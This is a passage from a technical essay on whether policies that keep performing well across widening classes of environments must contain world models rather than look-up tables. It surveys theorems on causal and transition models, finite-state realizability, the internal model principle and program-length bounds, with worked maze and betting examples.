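Altair prefers to score policies by expected utility, which requires a probability for each environment. The probabilities cannot all be equal if the class is infinite, and Altair would assign higher probabilities to environments with shorter descriptions. But whenever infinitely many probabilities sum to one, finitely many of them account for almost the entire total, so a table can do well on average by covering only the environments with those probabilities.

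The proof needs scores to be bounded, say between 0 and 1, and each environment to have a finite effective horizon, which means that events after some finite time make very little difference to the score. For any small ε > 0, there are finitely many environments whose probabilities sum to more than 1 − ε/2. In each of them, there is a time after which a policy's actions can change its score by at most ε/2. If there are finitely many possible observations up to that time, a finite table can list what the policy does in every history that can occur by then. The table's score is then within ε/2 of the policy's in each of these environments. The remaining environments add less than ε/2 to the difference between the average scores, so the table's average is within ε of the policy's.

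In the branching maze, let depth k have probability 1/2^k, and let the score at each depth be the fraction of exits that the policy reaches. The rule that follows the goal's address scores 1, "always left" scores 1/3, and the table complete to depth 10 scores about 0.999. When the score was the number of exits reached at all depths up to 30, the same table had about a millionth of the rule's score. If the probabilities shrink more slowly, a table can still come close to the rule's score, but it has to be larger. For example, if depth k has probability 1/(k(k + 1)), a table has to be complete to depth 99 to come within 1% of the rule's score, which takes about 1.2 × 10^32 rows.

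Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove a stronger result for discounted rewards, which count for less the later they arrive. If two policies agree for the first k steps, their scores differ by at most the share of the total discount weight that falls after step k. This bound holds in every environment, so it also holds for every weighted average across environments. If each reward counts for 90% as much as the one before, two policies that agree for 44 steps differ by less than 1% of the maximum score. With two possible observations, a table of about 3.5 × 10^13 rows is enough to match a policy for that many steps.

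AIXI is an idealised agent that maximises its expected reward over all computable environments, giving more weight to those with short programs. No computer program can implement AIXI exactly. But a finite table can store AIXI's actions for the first k steps and take one arbitrary action from then on. With a large enough k, this table comes as close as desired to AIXI's score, which is the highest possible. The result shows only that such a table exists, not how to find its entries.

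Under some choices of weights, even a table with no rows is nearly optimal. For any computable policy, Leike and Hutter construct weights under which its score is within ε of the maximum. Every computable environment keeps some weight, but most of the weight goes to one that behaves normally while the agent follows the chosen policy and never gives any reward after the first deviation. This construction covers the table with no rows because its policy, "do nothing", is computable.

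Dropping the weights and comparing policies one environment at a time also fails to exclude tables. Leike and Hutter prove that in the class of all computable environments, no policy does at least as well as another everywhere and better somewhere. If another policy beats a table in one environment, a second environment leads both to a history where they choose differently, then gives full reward forever after the table's choice and none after the other policy's. The same construction works for every policy, so this comparison excludes none of them.

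Hibbard, in *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments*, objects to weighted averages because they give more credit for easy environments than for difficult ones. He proposes scoring an agent by the hardest level it can pass. In his game, an evader outputs a 0 or a 1 in each round, and a predictor tries to guess which. In the version for finite-state machines, level m contains every evader with at most m internal states. A predictor passes a level if, against each evader in that level, its guesses are all correct from some round onwards.

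Every look-up table policy scores zero in this game. Once its rows run out, the table guesses the same symbol forever, and a one-state evader that always emits the other symbol defeats it. But for any level, Hibbard describes a finite-state predictor that passes. It simulates all the evaders at that level, guesses what the first one on its list would emit, and crosses off each evader whose simulated output proves wrong. He also shows that every finite-state predictor fails at some level. *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (2021) points out that the definition leaves implicit the case of an agent that passes every level and so has an infinite score.

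Cross's sum avoids the problem differently, by giving each starting condition the same weight however late it arrives. An average can also work if the tester recalculates it with equal weights each time the class grows. In the branching maze, any finite table's share of the goals up to depth n then falls towards zero as n increases.

### New environments with old histories

A short table can succeed in infinitely many environments if they all give the policy the same observations. For example, we could add infinitely many copies of the branching maze of depth 3 that differ only in places the policy cannot observe, such as the building beyond the exits. In every copy, the policy still receives a three-letter address and observes its own turns, so the 24 rows that cover the original maze also cover the copies.

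With Cross's scoring, this table scores 8n in n mazes, while "always left" scores n. The table's lead of 7n grows without limit, although under Cross's bound a table can have only a fixed lead over its default policy. If the leftmost and rightmost exits are never goals, both default policies score zero and a table with 18 rows scores 6n, so the table is more robust than either.

The bound does not apply here because its proof requires histories that show the exact starting state, and these do not. The number of environments is therefore a poor measure of how demanding a test is. Ruling out tables requires the number of history-goal pairs that the policy can tell apart to grow without limit.

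### One choice between two doors

Even when every new goal comes with a new history, a table's default action may be good enough. Suppose each enlargement adds a numbered room with two doors, and the policy can read the number. The goal is to leave by the left door in odd-numbered rooms and the right door in even-numbered ones. A finite table eventually runs out of rows, but if its default is "left", it still succeeds in half of the remaining rooms.

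Even a policy that succeeds in every room scores at most twice as much as "always left". Cross's ranking ignores constant factors, so no policy ranks as more robust than this default policy, and the argument that infers loops in an automaton from robustness does not apply.

Making each goal harder does not exclude tables if the difficulty stays fixed. Suppose each enlargement adds a distinguishable maze of depth 20 in which any exit may be the goal. "Always left" reaches one of the 1,048,576 exits, while the rule that follows the address reaches all of them. The rule is better by a constant factor of about a million, however many mazes are added. In the original branching maze, the ratio increases with depth, so the rule's score grows faster than that of any default policy.

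Stating the bound as a difference, as in the previous section, solves part of the problem. In the numbered rooms, a perfect policy's lead over "always left" grows by one point for every two rooms, so it eventually exceeds the lead that any given table could have. But this excludes tables only if the tester demands a score well above one half, because "always left" already earns half the points. For the order of growth to separate policies from tables, each default policy's share of the best achievable score must fall towards zero.

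### Tables that follow a calculation

A perfect policy for the numbered rooms can divide the room number by 2 and consult a table with two rows, one for each remainder. By Cross's definition this is not a look-up table policy, because it uses both actions for infinitely many inputs. Harwood conceded to his commenters that there is a spectrum between tables and computation, and this policy falls on it. The commenters' examples include programs that keep only the remainder after dividing the input by N (the input modulo N) and programs that apply a hash function, which scrambles an input into a number within a fixed range.

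These hybrids use a table with N rows, one for each remainder, which gives an action for every whole number, so enlarging the environment class cannot produce a number without a row. Harwood's example is a function that takes a number modulo 10 and squares the result, which needs only ten rows. Given 4,327, the program reduces it to 7 and looks up 49.

Harwood does not count this program as a look-up table, because inputs such as 7, 17 and 4,327 share a row. He concludes that the program computes part of the function directly, and that this part captures something important about the function. He calls his criterion slightly arbitrary and accepts that a test for tables used anywhere inside a program could count only the different outputs. A maze with two actions has at most two different outputs, so such a test would have almost no power there. One commenter thinks the distinction matters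 less than Harwood suggests, because almost all real programs mix algorithms with look-up, and the choice of algorithm nearly always matters more.

In the textbook's two-square vacuum world, the machine's rule is to clean the current square if it is dirty and otherwise move to the other square. A policy that keeps only its latest observation can follow this rule with a table of four rows instead of 1.5 × 10^602. *Intelligent Agents* claims that no policy has a higher expected score in that world, where each clean square earns a point at each step. The same rule would fail on an unknown floor plan, because the machine would have to explore.

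Hybrids also show that widening the class can exclude tables without making the task harder. Suppose the tester paints a different serial number inside each copy of the depth-3 maze. Every history is now new, and the table with 24 rows fails in any copy it does not list. But a policy that ignores the serial number and uses the same 24 rows succeeds in every copy. The wider class therefore excludes tables in Cross's sense, but still allows a policy that differs from a table only in ignoring the serial number.

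Hutter (2014), in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, proves a result that covers every environment. He considers maps that sort all possible histories into finitely many groups, with a table that lists one action per group. He shows that for every environment, some map and table together are nearly optimal, and that the maximum size of the table is the same for all environments. For example, suppose there are two actions, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and each reward counts for 90% as much as the one before, so the total is never more than 10. Then a table with at most nine million rows is enough to come within one point of the best achievable total in any environment.

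This result depends almost entirely on the map. For each history, the map calculates the best total reward that could follow each action, and it groups together histories for which these figures are almost equal. Hutter acknowledges that anyone who knew the figures could simply choose the best action, but he is interested in algorithms that learn a suitable map from experience. If a map may use this much information, it could also return the best action directly, and the table would need only one row per action. Any policy can be split into a map and a table in this way, so no enlargement of the environment class can exclude all hybrids without excluding every policy.

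An enlargement can still exclude hybrids that use a particular calculation, by adding two inputs that the calculation treats as the same but that need different actions. In the branching maze, suppose the only goal at each depth is at the end of a path that turns left at junctions 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and right at all the others. Suppose also that a policy chooses each turn by looking up the junction's number modulo N in a table. Junctions N² and N² + N share a row, but only the first is a square, because the next square after N² is N² + 2N + 1. The policy must therefore take a wrong turn by junction N² + N, and its total score stays below N² + N at every greater depth. This excludes every table of remainders, for any N, as well as every ordinary table. A rule that checks whether the junction's number is a square succeeds at every depth, though it doesn't plan either. Excluding hybrids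 in general requires a limit on the calculation itself, such as a maximum program length, which is a condition on the policy's internals.

### Following the left wall

Altair's rule for mazes without loops, "stay against the left wall", is a hybrid of this type. Suppose a robot can see whether the way is open to its left, straight ahead and to its right, which gives eight possible observations. It goes left if it can, otherwise straight ahead, otherwise right, and if all three are blocked it turns back. A table with eight rows is enough if the robot looks up only the latest observation and ignores the rest of the history.

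The rule works because a passage in a loop-free maze leads to a branch that has no other connection to the rest of the maze. If the branch is a dead end, the robot turns round and comes out. If it divides into smaller branches, the robot goes into each in turn, starting from the left, and comes out before entering the next. The robot therefore explores the whole of any branch before leaving it. It uses each passage at most once in each direction, so in a maze with a million passages it reaches the end within two million moves.

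Loop-free mazes can be arbitrarily large and require endlessly varied sequences of turns, so a suitable series of them excludes every finite table of histories. The wall-following rule still achieves the maximum score, although it uses no memory of past locations.

Wall-following fails once mazes can contain loops. Suppose the entrance leads into a ring-shaped corridor, and the end of the maze is in a passage off the inner side of the ring. The robot keeps to the outer wall, so it circles forever and never enters the passage. A policy that records which passages it has used can search the whole maze, and that record is at least a rudimentary model of the maze.

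Wall-following could also fail under a deadline, since the robot may explore a huge branch on the left when the end is one turn to the right. But any policy that enters an unfamiliar maze without clues can make the same mistake. A deadline therefore favours planning over wall-following only if the policy can learn something about the maze before it has to choose a branch.

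## Theorems about the policies that keep performing well

A wall-following robot can cope with a loop-free maze a thousand times larger than any it has been in, because in every such maze a branch leads back only to its own entrance. The rule that follows the goal's address in the branching maze also works at every depth, because the address always lists the correct turns in order. That one instruction replaces a table's rows for every junction on every route. A finite rule can be right on infinitely many inputs if they share a regularity and the rule uses it, so some policies should keep performing well when the class of environments becomes too wide for any finite table.

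They survive only while the regularity continues. Suppose that in every maze deeper than 10, "left" in the address means a right turn and "right" means a left turn. The rule then reaches the wrong exit for every new goal, so its score stays at 2,046. The table complete to depth 10 still gains one point per maze from its default, so it overtakes the rule at depth 11.

A more flexible policy could also perform well in this wider class of mazes if it could find out which kind of maze it was in. Suppose each maze opens with a practice junction whose letter is always "left", and a light marks the correct turn. A policy that remembers which side the light was on can then read the rest of the address correctly in both kinds of maze. It relies on the broader regularity that each maze keeps to one convention throughout, and it stores one bit about which kind of maze it is in. More varied environments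 would require a larger record. This is the informal argument for expecting policies that keep performing well to contain world models.

### Environments that defeat a given policy

No deterministic policy keeps performing well under every possible widening. For any such policy, a tester can set up an endless series of numbered rooms with two doors each, run a copy of the policy to find out which door it will choose in each room, and put the goal behind the other one. The policy then fails in every room, although a policy that always did the opposite would succeed in all of them. A more sophisticated policy does no better, because the tester's copy is equally sophisticated. Hibbard's game and Leike and Hutter's comparison of policies rely on similar traps.

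A policy that tosses a fair coin in each room avoids total failure, because it has a one-half chance of finding the goal wherever the tester puts it. Coin-tossing helps less in a branching maze of depth 20, where the policy reaches any given exit about once in a million runs.

A tester who adds every possible environment cannot distinguish policies by their scores. Suppose each room comes in two versions, one with the goal on the left and one with it on the right, and the policy cannot tell them apart. If the tester includes both versions, every deterministic policy succeeds in exactly one version of each room, so planners, look-up tables and default policies all gain points at the same rate.

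A claim that a policy keeps performing well as the class of environments widens must therefore specify which environments are added. Tables are still easier to rule out than other policies, because they all fail on a single series of environments, such as the branching mazes, whereas the trap with the two doors has to be built separately for each policy.

### The limits of finite memory

Even without a hostile tester, a policy can run out of memory. Vardhan (2026), in *Realizability for Finite State Reactive Agents*, models a policy as a finite automaton that outputs an action as soon as it reads each observation. Vardhan proves that such a machine can implement a deterministic behaviour exactly when the behaviour meets three conditions:

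- It produces one action for each observation.
- It never revises an earlier action in the light of a later observation.
- Its possible histories fall into finitely many classes, where two histories belong to the same class if every continuation leads to the same further actions after both.

The proof starts with a machine that has q states and implements the behaviour. Two histories that leave it in the same state must belong to the same class, so there are at most q classes. Conversely, the classes can serve as the states of a machine that implements the behaviour, because a history's class and the next observation together determine the next action and the next class.

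One of Vardhan's examples is a machine that reads a binary number digit by digit and outputs the remainder after division by 3. It needs only three states, however long the number is. Another machine outputs 1 whenever the number of 1s it has read so far is a perfect square, and 0 otherwise. This rule is just as easy to describe, but no machine with a finite number of states can implement it.

To see why, take two histories with m and n ones, where m is smaller than n. Choose a number t larger than n and add t² − m further ones to both. The first history now has t² ones, which is a square. The second has t² + (n − m), which is more than t² but less than the next square, (t + 1)². The two histories therefore belong to different classes. This works for any such m and n, so there are infinitely many classes.

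Suppose a policy with 1,000 internal states is in the maze whose correct path turns left only at square-numbered junctions, and it receives the same observation at every junction. Between junctions 250,000 (500²) and 251,001 (501²), the path has 1,000 right turns in a row. If the policy makes all of them, it has entered a loop in which it only turns right, so it misses the left turn at junction 251,001. A counter that can grow needs only 18 bits to count that far.

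Vardhan's model specifies what the machine reads, so nobody can make a policy qualify by writing the right action into the encoding, as they could with Cross's automata. But the three conditions do not separate rules from tables. A finite table also meets them, because it always gives the default action once the history is longer than its longest row.

Every real machine has finite memory, so it can be robust only up to some problem size. A theorem about structure is therefore easier to apply if it requires competence only up to a stated limit, as several recent theorems do.

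### Causal models from adaptation to shifts

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) study policies that make a single decision after observing part of the world. They describe the world with a causal model, a graph with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, plus the probabilities of each variable's values given its direct causes. The model also predicts the results of interventions, in which something outside the system sets or alters a variable.

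The theorems assume that the decision affects the payoff but not the other variables that affect the payoff, as when a forecaster predicts the weather without changing it. They also assume that the best policy depends on the probabilities. The second assumption resembles the requirement that a table's default action not be good enough everywhere.

Shifts in the world widen the class of environments. Each shift changes variables by rules that don't depend on the values of any other variables, such as fixing a value, adding a constant or swapping yes and no. The tester can also mix shifts, for example by applying one with probability 0.3 and another with probability 0.7, and each mixture has its own policy. Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all such tasks, the optimal policies under every mixture determine the full causal model of the variables that influence the payoff. The exceptions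 are finely balanced cases, such as a variable that changes how widely the payoff varies but not its average.

If each policy falls short of the best expected payoff by at most δ, one can still reconstruct an approximate causal model. The error in its probabilities grows in proportion to δ when δ is small, and the model's graph may lack some weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with small regret.

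The proof finds the mixtures at which the best decision changes. Suppose a policy earns a point for correctly predicting rain or no rain, and rain has an unknown probability q above one half. The tester prevents rain with probability p and otherwise leaves the weather alone. Rain then has probability (1 − p)q, and the policy should predict rain as long as this is above one half. If the policy switches to "no rain" at p = 0.375, then 0.625q = 0.5, so q = 0.8. To find out whether wind affects rain, the tester can fix the wind at different strengths and check whether q changes.

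### World models from multi-step goals

Richens and colleagues keep the environment fixed and widen the set of goals instead. The policy is deterministic and observes the full state. A goal is either a sequence of sub-goals, each of which must happen now, at the next step or eventually, or a choice between several such sequences. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth up to n, the policy's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

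Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy's choices determine an estimate of P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the bound is 0.075 for n = 101 and 0.0075 for n = 10,001. It shrinks towards zero as n grows for any fixed δ below 1, so even a policy that often fails must reflect the probabilities accurately if it keeps to the same δ for very deep goals.

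The proof turns each probability into a series of bets. Suppose a robot on ice has a 35% chance of moving forward each time it tries. To achieve the goal the tester gives it, the robot must either press a red button and then succeed in at most k of its next 20 attempts, or press a blue button and then succeed in more than k. The robot cannot influence how the attempts turn out, so only its choice of button matters.

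With k = 6, blue is better, because the probability that more than six attempts succeed is 58%. With k = 7, red is better, because the probability that at most seven succeed is 60%. The switch from blue to red between k = 6 and k = 7 implies a success rate of about a third. With more attempts, the rate implied by the switch is closer to the true rate, so the error falls with depth.

Richens and colleagues also prove that no such estimate is possible for a policy that is optimal only for goals about the next step. The policy's choices may show which of two actions is more likely to succeed, but not how likely either is.

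They tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions, on policies trained with varying amounts of experience. Every policy failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't cover any of them. Still, the recovered probabilities were close to the true ones on average. The error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which a policy's average regret stayed within 4%. The results are encouraging, but the environment was very small.

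Achieving new goals requires less information about the world than adapting to new environments. When two parts of the state change at the same time, the transition probabilities usually don't determine which one influences the other. Richens and colleagues point out that a policy can achieve every goal without this information, but needs it to adapt to interventions on either part.

### Randomised policies and hidden states

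Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, shows that even a policy that chooses at random must learn the odds if δ is below one half. Proofs that use bets of this kind need this limit, because a policy that chooses its button by coin toss always has at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choices reveal nothing about the odds.

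Below that limit, a sufficiently one-sided bet still forces the policy to favour the better side. With δ = 0.2, it must do so whenever the better side has a chance above 62.5%. The robot on ice then has to favour blue up to k = 5 and red from k = 8, but it may lean either way at 6 and 7. The point at which its preference changes is therefore less informative. For n attempts per bet, Cifuentes obtains an error of at most

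√(2P(1 − P)L/n) + 2L/(3n) + 1/n, where L = log(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)).

With P = 0.5 and 1,000 attempts, this is about 0.024 for δ = 0.2 and 0.048 for δ = 0.49. The model can still be recovered when choices are random, but it is coarser.

Cifuentes also simplifies the bets for deterministic policies. The tester offers a choice between "the next r attempts all succeed" and "the next t attempts all fail", instead of counting successes. An optimal robot on ice would choose two successes in a row over five failures in a row, but four failures in a row over two successes. Those two choices place its success rate between 0.346 and 0.382. With longer sequences, the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than before, and the policy has to be competent at far fewer goals.

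In the extension to hidden states, the bound for randomised policies holds even when every state looks the same to the policy, so that it observes nothing useful. Cifuentes explains that this is because the bets have no deadline. A robot that wanders at random in the dark will eventually make its 20 attempts, and the goal counts as achieved even if the robot never finds out. The robot's only informed decision is which button to choose at the start, and it needs the right odds for that. If the goals referred to observations instead, a policy that observed nothing could be optimal without any knowledge of the environment. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for delay might make the theorem false.

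### Low regret on average

The policies that Richens and colleagues trained did not meet a guarantee covering every goal, and most real systems probably would not either. Nayebi requires only low average regret over bets about all the transitions and all values of k, and allows the policy to choose at random.

Suppose the better side of a bet wins with probability ½ + m, and the policy picks the worse side with probability w. Its regret, as a fraction of the best possible chance, is

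w · 4m/(1 + 2m).

If the sides have chances of 75% and 25%, for example, a regret of 0.1 means that the policy picks the worse side 15% of the time. A bet with nearly even odds reveals little, because the wrong choice costs almost nothing. Nayebi therefore sets a minimum margin γ and treats the closer bets separately. If the average regret is at most r and each bet has n attempts, the average error in the recovered probabilities is at most

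√((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)) / √n + r(1 + 2γ)/(4γ),

plus a term that shrinks like 1/n. With γ = 0.25, 10,000 attempts and an average regret of 2%, the two main terms add up to about 0.047.

For a fixed γ, more attempts reduce only the first term. That is reasonable, because a policy with average regret of 2% could be completely wrong about 2% of the transitions. The worst-case bound of Richens and colleagues does not allow for such gaps, so it can shrink to zero.

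When the policy sees only part of the state, Nayebi instead concludes that the memory of a policy with low regret must distinguish any two histories after which the right choices are opposite in bets with large margins.

Nayebi also shows that exact transition probabilities may not determine what would have happened after a different action. In one world, the next state matches a hidden coin flip, 0 or 1, whichever action is taken. In another, the next state matches the coin after action 0 and is its opposite after action 1. In both worlds, each action leads to state 0 or state 1 with equal probability. But if action 0 has just led to state 1, action 1 would have led to state 1 in the first world and to state 0 in the second.

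### Tables that satisfy the theorems

The procedures that recover these models use only a policy's choices, so they can be applied to a table. For any fixed depth and any δ above zero, some finite table satisfies Richens and colleagues' premise. There are finitely many goals up to that depth, and for each one an optimal policy achieves almost its full chance of success within some finite time. A table that covers every possible history up to the longest of those times, with rows for each goal, does almost as well. The theorem then applies to the table, and a tester can recover a world model from it. Nayebi's premise is even easier for a table to satisfy, because it concerns an average and so can hold even if some rows are missing.

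The tester needs only a small part of such a table to recover the model. An environment with 20 states and five actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. With 50 attempts per bet, k can take 51 values, so there are 102,000 bets. The estimates use only the opening move of each bet, so the tester would recover the same probabilities from a table with just those 102,000 rows as from the full table. The smaller table would fail at least four-fifths of the goals, because it always takes its default action after the opening move.

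The theorem about causal models is a little harder for a table to satisfy. There are infinitely many mixtures of shifts, so a finite table cannot list a decision for each, and no single default is close to optimal for all the rest. But a policy could round the probabilities in the mixture to the nearest thousandth and then look up its decision. Its regret would be small, because a slight change in the mixture changes the expected payoffs only slightly. This policy combines a table with calculation, and the tester can recover an approximate causal model from it as well.

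Finite tables fail if goals can be arbitrarily deep. As in Cross's theorem, a table runs out of rows and then fails every goal that requires an opening move other than its default, so it cannot keep the same δ below 1 at every depth. This argument does not depend on recovering a model.

The theorems establish that a successful policy must carry accurate information about its environment in some form. Richens and colleagues accept that their theorem shows only that the policy encodes a world model, not that it uses the model to plan.

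Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, argue that a table is not a realistic alternative to a world model in a complex environment. To choose between walking to campus and taking the bus, for example, a table needs an entry for every combination of weather, bus reliability, timing and goals. With 20 such features and ten possible values for each, the table has 10^20 rows, and every further feature multiplies that number by ten. A policy needs only a handful of facts if it represents separately that rain makes walking worse and that delays make the bus worse. In an unfamiliar situation, a table-based system can at best interpolate between its entries, which goes wrong when the features interact in unexpected ways.

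This is a good argument against giant tables in actual machines. But it adds a limit on size, which none of the theorems assumes. Adlam and colleagues also conclude that a policy that chooses well across many situations must predict the outcome of each possible action. The rule for the branching maze is a counterexample, since it always chooses correctly without predicting anything.

### The internal model principle

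Control theorists had claimed long before these theorems that good control requires a model. The best-known version is Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem (1970). Thobani, in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, objects that under this theorem a regulator counts as a model of a system whenever the system's state determines the regulator's state. Suppose the ground around a golf hole slopes so that every putt goes in. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is then a good regulator, and its angle is a constant function of the hole's location, so it counts as a model of that location. By the same reasoning, a default policy would count as a model of any environment in which it happened to succeed.

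The internal model principle, which control theorists developed from the 1970s onwards, is stricter. *The Internal Model Principle*, an explanatory post from Dovetail's fellowship, sets out a general version by W. M. Wonham. In this version, a controller and its environment evolve together by a fixed rule and stay within a set of good states. While they do, the controller receives no error signal, so its current state alone determines its next one. The full sequence of controller states must also be enough to identify the whole system's starting state.

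Therefore, no two of these good states share a controller state. If two did, the controller would go through the same sequence of states from both, and we could not tell from that sequence which one the system had started in. Each controller state therefore corresponds to exactly one state of the whole system, and the controller's changes mirror the system's. Take, for example, a motor that keeps a telescope pointed at a star. Once the star is centred, there is no error to correct, so the motor has to keep turning at the right rate by itself, and its position matches the Earth's rotation at every moment.

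The principle allows stored answers. A motor that steps through a list of positions, starting again after each rotation, satisfies the conditions just as well as a motor that calculates where the star will be. The motor with the list is a hybrid rather than a look-up table policy, because it reuses the same rows forever.

Thobani argues that the conditions also hold for a bicycle's suspension. The environment is the height of the ground under the front wheel and the change in height at the next step. The controller is the spring, and the good states are those in which the bicycle is level. Thobani supposes that each change in height is half the previous one until it drops below 0.1, after which the ground is flat. A change of 0.8 is followed by changes of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, and then by none. The height of the ground determines the force on the spring, and the force determines its length,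 so each state of the ground corresponds to a different state of the spring. The spring's states also follow a fixed rule of their own, because the ground's states do.

The spring matches the ground only because the ground is pushing on it, and we can't use it to learn about the ground ahead without riding over that ground. So nobody would say that the spring has a model of the ground.

One could amend the principle so that the environment must not affect the controller once control is perfect. Thobani's counterexample is a rock on a beach where high and low waves alternate. A high first wave throws the rock permanently up the beach, and a low one drags it down to the seabed. The rock also contains a natural clock, its steady radioactive emissions. One can work out the height of every later wave from the clock's state and the rock's location, although no later wave affects either. The rock's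 states can then be grouped so that each group corresponds to one wave height, and the rock meets the stricter condition. But the match comes from whoever chooses the grouping, much as an encoding could be wholly responsible for what Cross's automata appear to do.

Thobani concludes that a genuine model must make predictions an agent can use, and that the match between model and world must help explain the agent's success. The models that Richens and colleagues recover are better than the spring or the rock in one respect, because a single fixed procedure extracts actual transition probabilities from every competent policy, without anyone having to invent a mapping for each case. But extracting those probabilities doesn't show that the policy uses them. A planner might work out many bets from one stored probability, whereas a table stores the answer to each bet separately.

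## Excluding tables by limiting program length

A table stores each of its answers separately, so the size of a policy's program is sometimes enough to rule out a table. Altair proposes using this as a filter by considering only policies whose description length, the number of bits in the program that implements the policy, is at most some number n.

A limit on program length can exclude look-up tables because, as Altair points out, the number of rows in a complete table grows exponentially with time. With two possible observations and two actions, a complete table for T steps takes at least 2^(T+1) − 2 bits, one for each row. A cap of one million bits therefore excludes the table for any run of 19 steps or more, and doubling the cap allows only one more step.

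Unlike a table, a rule doesn't need a longer program to handle more inputs or longer ones. As Harwood observes, the program for x + 1 has the same length whether it runs on one string of two bits or on a hundred strings of a trillion bits, though it may need more memory for the longer strings.

A shorter program with the same behaviour as a table may fall within the cap. Altair suggests that "the structure of the compression becomes the structure of the shorter policy". Few tables have such a program. For runs of 20 steps, there are 2^2,097,150 ways to fill in the action column, but fewer than 2^1,000,001 programs of a million bits or less. The cap therefore excludes all but a tiny fraction of possible behaviours, and those that remain have some regularity that a program can use.

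The number of rows grows exponentially with the number of steps only if the environments can produce exponentially many histories. In a deterministic environment, a deterministic policy can have only one history at each step. A table for 100 such environments and 1,000 steps needs at most 100,000 rows, so limiting program length to a million bits may not exclude it.

### Leaving room for an agent

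If the cap is too low, no policy within it performs well, because a ten-line program can do only so much. Altair therefore requires the cap n to be at least the length of some policy that is an agent. Under that condition, Altair expects the surviving policies to have more agent structure as runs get longer, as the required performance rises, and as the cap falls.

The condition also means that the cap excludes a table only if the table is longer than the agent. On a small test, the table may well be shorter. Harwood notes that a table can be the shortest program for a function with few inputs if the program that calculates the function is long.

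Suppose the shortest agent that solves the branching maze is a million bits long. The cap must then be at least a million bits. A table that uses one bit per row can cover every goal down to depth 15 with 917,506 bits, which fits under the cap. At depth 16 the table would need 1,966,082 bits, so a million-bit cap would exclude it.

Lowering the cap doesn't help in this maze. The rule that follows the goal's address takes only a line or two of code, perhaps 1,000 bits. A cap below a million bits excludes the agent but still allows the rule. The shortest policy with a perfect score here has less agent structure than a longer one.

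### The choice of programming language

The same policy can have a short program in one language and a long one in another, but the difference in length is limited. Any general-purpose language can run programs from another through an interpreter, a program that carries out the other language's instructions. A policy's shortest programs in two languages therefore differ in length by at most the length of an interpreter, whatever the policy. If the interpreter takes 100,000 bits, the choice of language hardly matters for a table of a billion bits.

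The choice of programming language can matter a great deal for a fixed cap of 10,000 bits, because someone could design a language in which a single letter stands for the complete maze table to depth 10. Leike and Hutter use the same freedom to construct weights under which a policy that does nothing is almost optimal. A length cap is therefore informative only if the tester chooses the language before seeing the table and the language has no such commands built in.

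There is also no general procedure for finding the shortest program with a given behaviour. A tester can measure only the length of the program somebody has written, which may be a short rule with a million bits of unused code attached. So a tester can rule out a table if the program is short enough, but can't conclude that there is a table just because the program is long.

### The smallest table for a given test

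Harwood works out how many correct answers it takes to rule out that a program of known length is a look-up table. The program is in a black box that takes in strings and returns strings, apparently by calculating some function f. Harwood defines a look-up table as a program that stores a list with a representation of each input-output pair and searches it for the input it receives. If such a program answers every test correctly, its list must contain at least the pairs in the tests.

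A table of 100 inputs and 100 outputs, each a billion bits long, would take up 200 billion bits if written out in full. But the program can store a short code for each string and a routine that translates between strings and codes. Harwood counts this as a table too, and looks for the smallest table.

Let the table have m entries, half of them inputs and half outputs. Some strings may appear more than once, for example because two inputs have the same output. If there are N different strings, and string i appears nᵢ times with a code of lᵢ bits, the total length is

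L = n₁l₁ + n₂l₂ + … + n_N·l_N.

The codes stand in one unbroken row of bits, so there must be only one way to divide the row into codes. Encodings with this property are uniquely decodable, and their code lengths satisfy the Kraft-McMillan inequality:

2^(−l₁) + 2^(−l₂) + … + 2^(−l_N) ≤ 1.

The inequality limits the codes to a total of 1. A one-bit code adds 1/2 to the total, a two-bit code adds 1/4 and a three-bit code adds 1/8. The codes 0, 10 and 11 already add up to 1, so making room for a fourth string would require lengthening at least one of them.

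The smallest table spends the entire budget, because any remainder could pay for shortening a code. Harwood finds the best way to spend it with Lagrange multipliers, a standard method for minimising a quantity under a constraint. Shortening code i slightly saves space in proportion to nᵢ and costs budget in proportion to 2^(−lᵢ). At the minimum, the saving per unit of budget must be the same for every code, since otherwise one could save space by shortening one code and lengthening another. So nᵢ is proportional to 2^(−lᵢ). The nᵢ add up to m and the 2^(−lᵢ) add up to 1, which gives nᵢ = m·2^(−lᵢ), or

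lᵢ = log₂(m/nᵢ).

The most common strings get the shortest codes. The smallest possible total is then

L_min = the sum, over all i, of nᵢ·log₂(m/nᵢ) = m·H,

where H is the entropy of the entries, the average number of bits per entry under this encoding. Real codes have whole numbers of bits, so an actual table may be longer than L_min but not shorter.

For example, suppose the box answers 2, 3, 4 and 5 when given 1, 2, 3 and 4. The table has eight entries. The strings 1 and 5 each appear once and get three bits, while 2, 3 and 4 each appear twice and get two bits per appearance. The total is 18 bits, or 2.25 bits per entry.

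If all the inputs and outputs are different, every nᵢ is 1 and L_min = m·log₂m. A 10,000-bit program that has given 501 correct answers might still be a table, because the smallest table has 1,002 entries and takes about 9,989 bits. After 502 correct answers, the smallest table has 1,004 entries and takes about 10,011 bits, so the program can't be a table in Harwood's sense. If the routines for searching and translating are known to take at least 2,000 bits, 413 correct answers are enough to rule out a table.

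Harwood gives the example of a million-bit program that seems to add a thousand zeros to the end of each string. He needs about 31,500 tests to rule out a table. Altair hopes for a theorem that measures length by the number of parameters in a machine learning model. A model with a billion 16-bit parameters would have to give about 275 million correct answers before this bound ruled out a table.

### Tables below the bound

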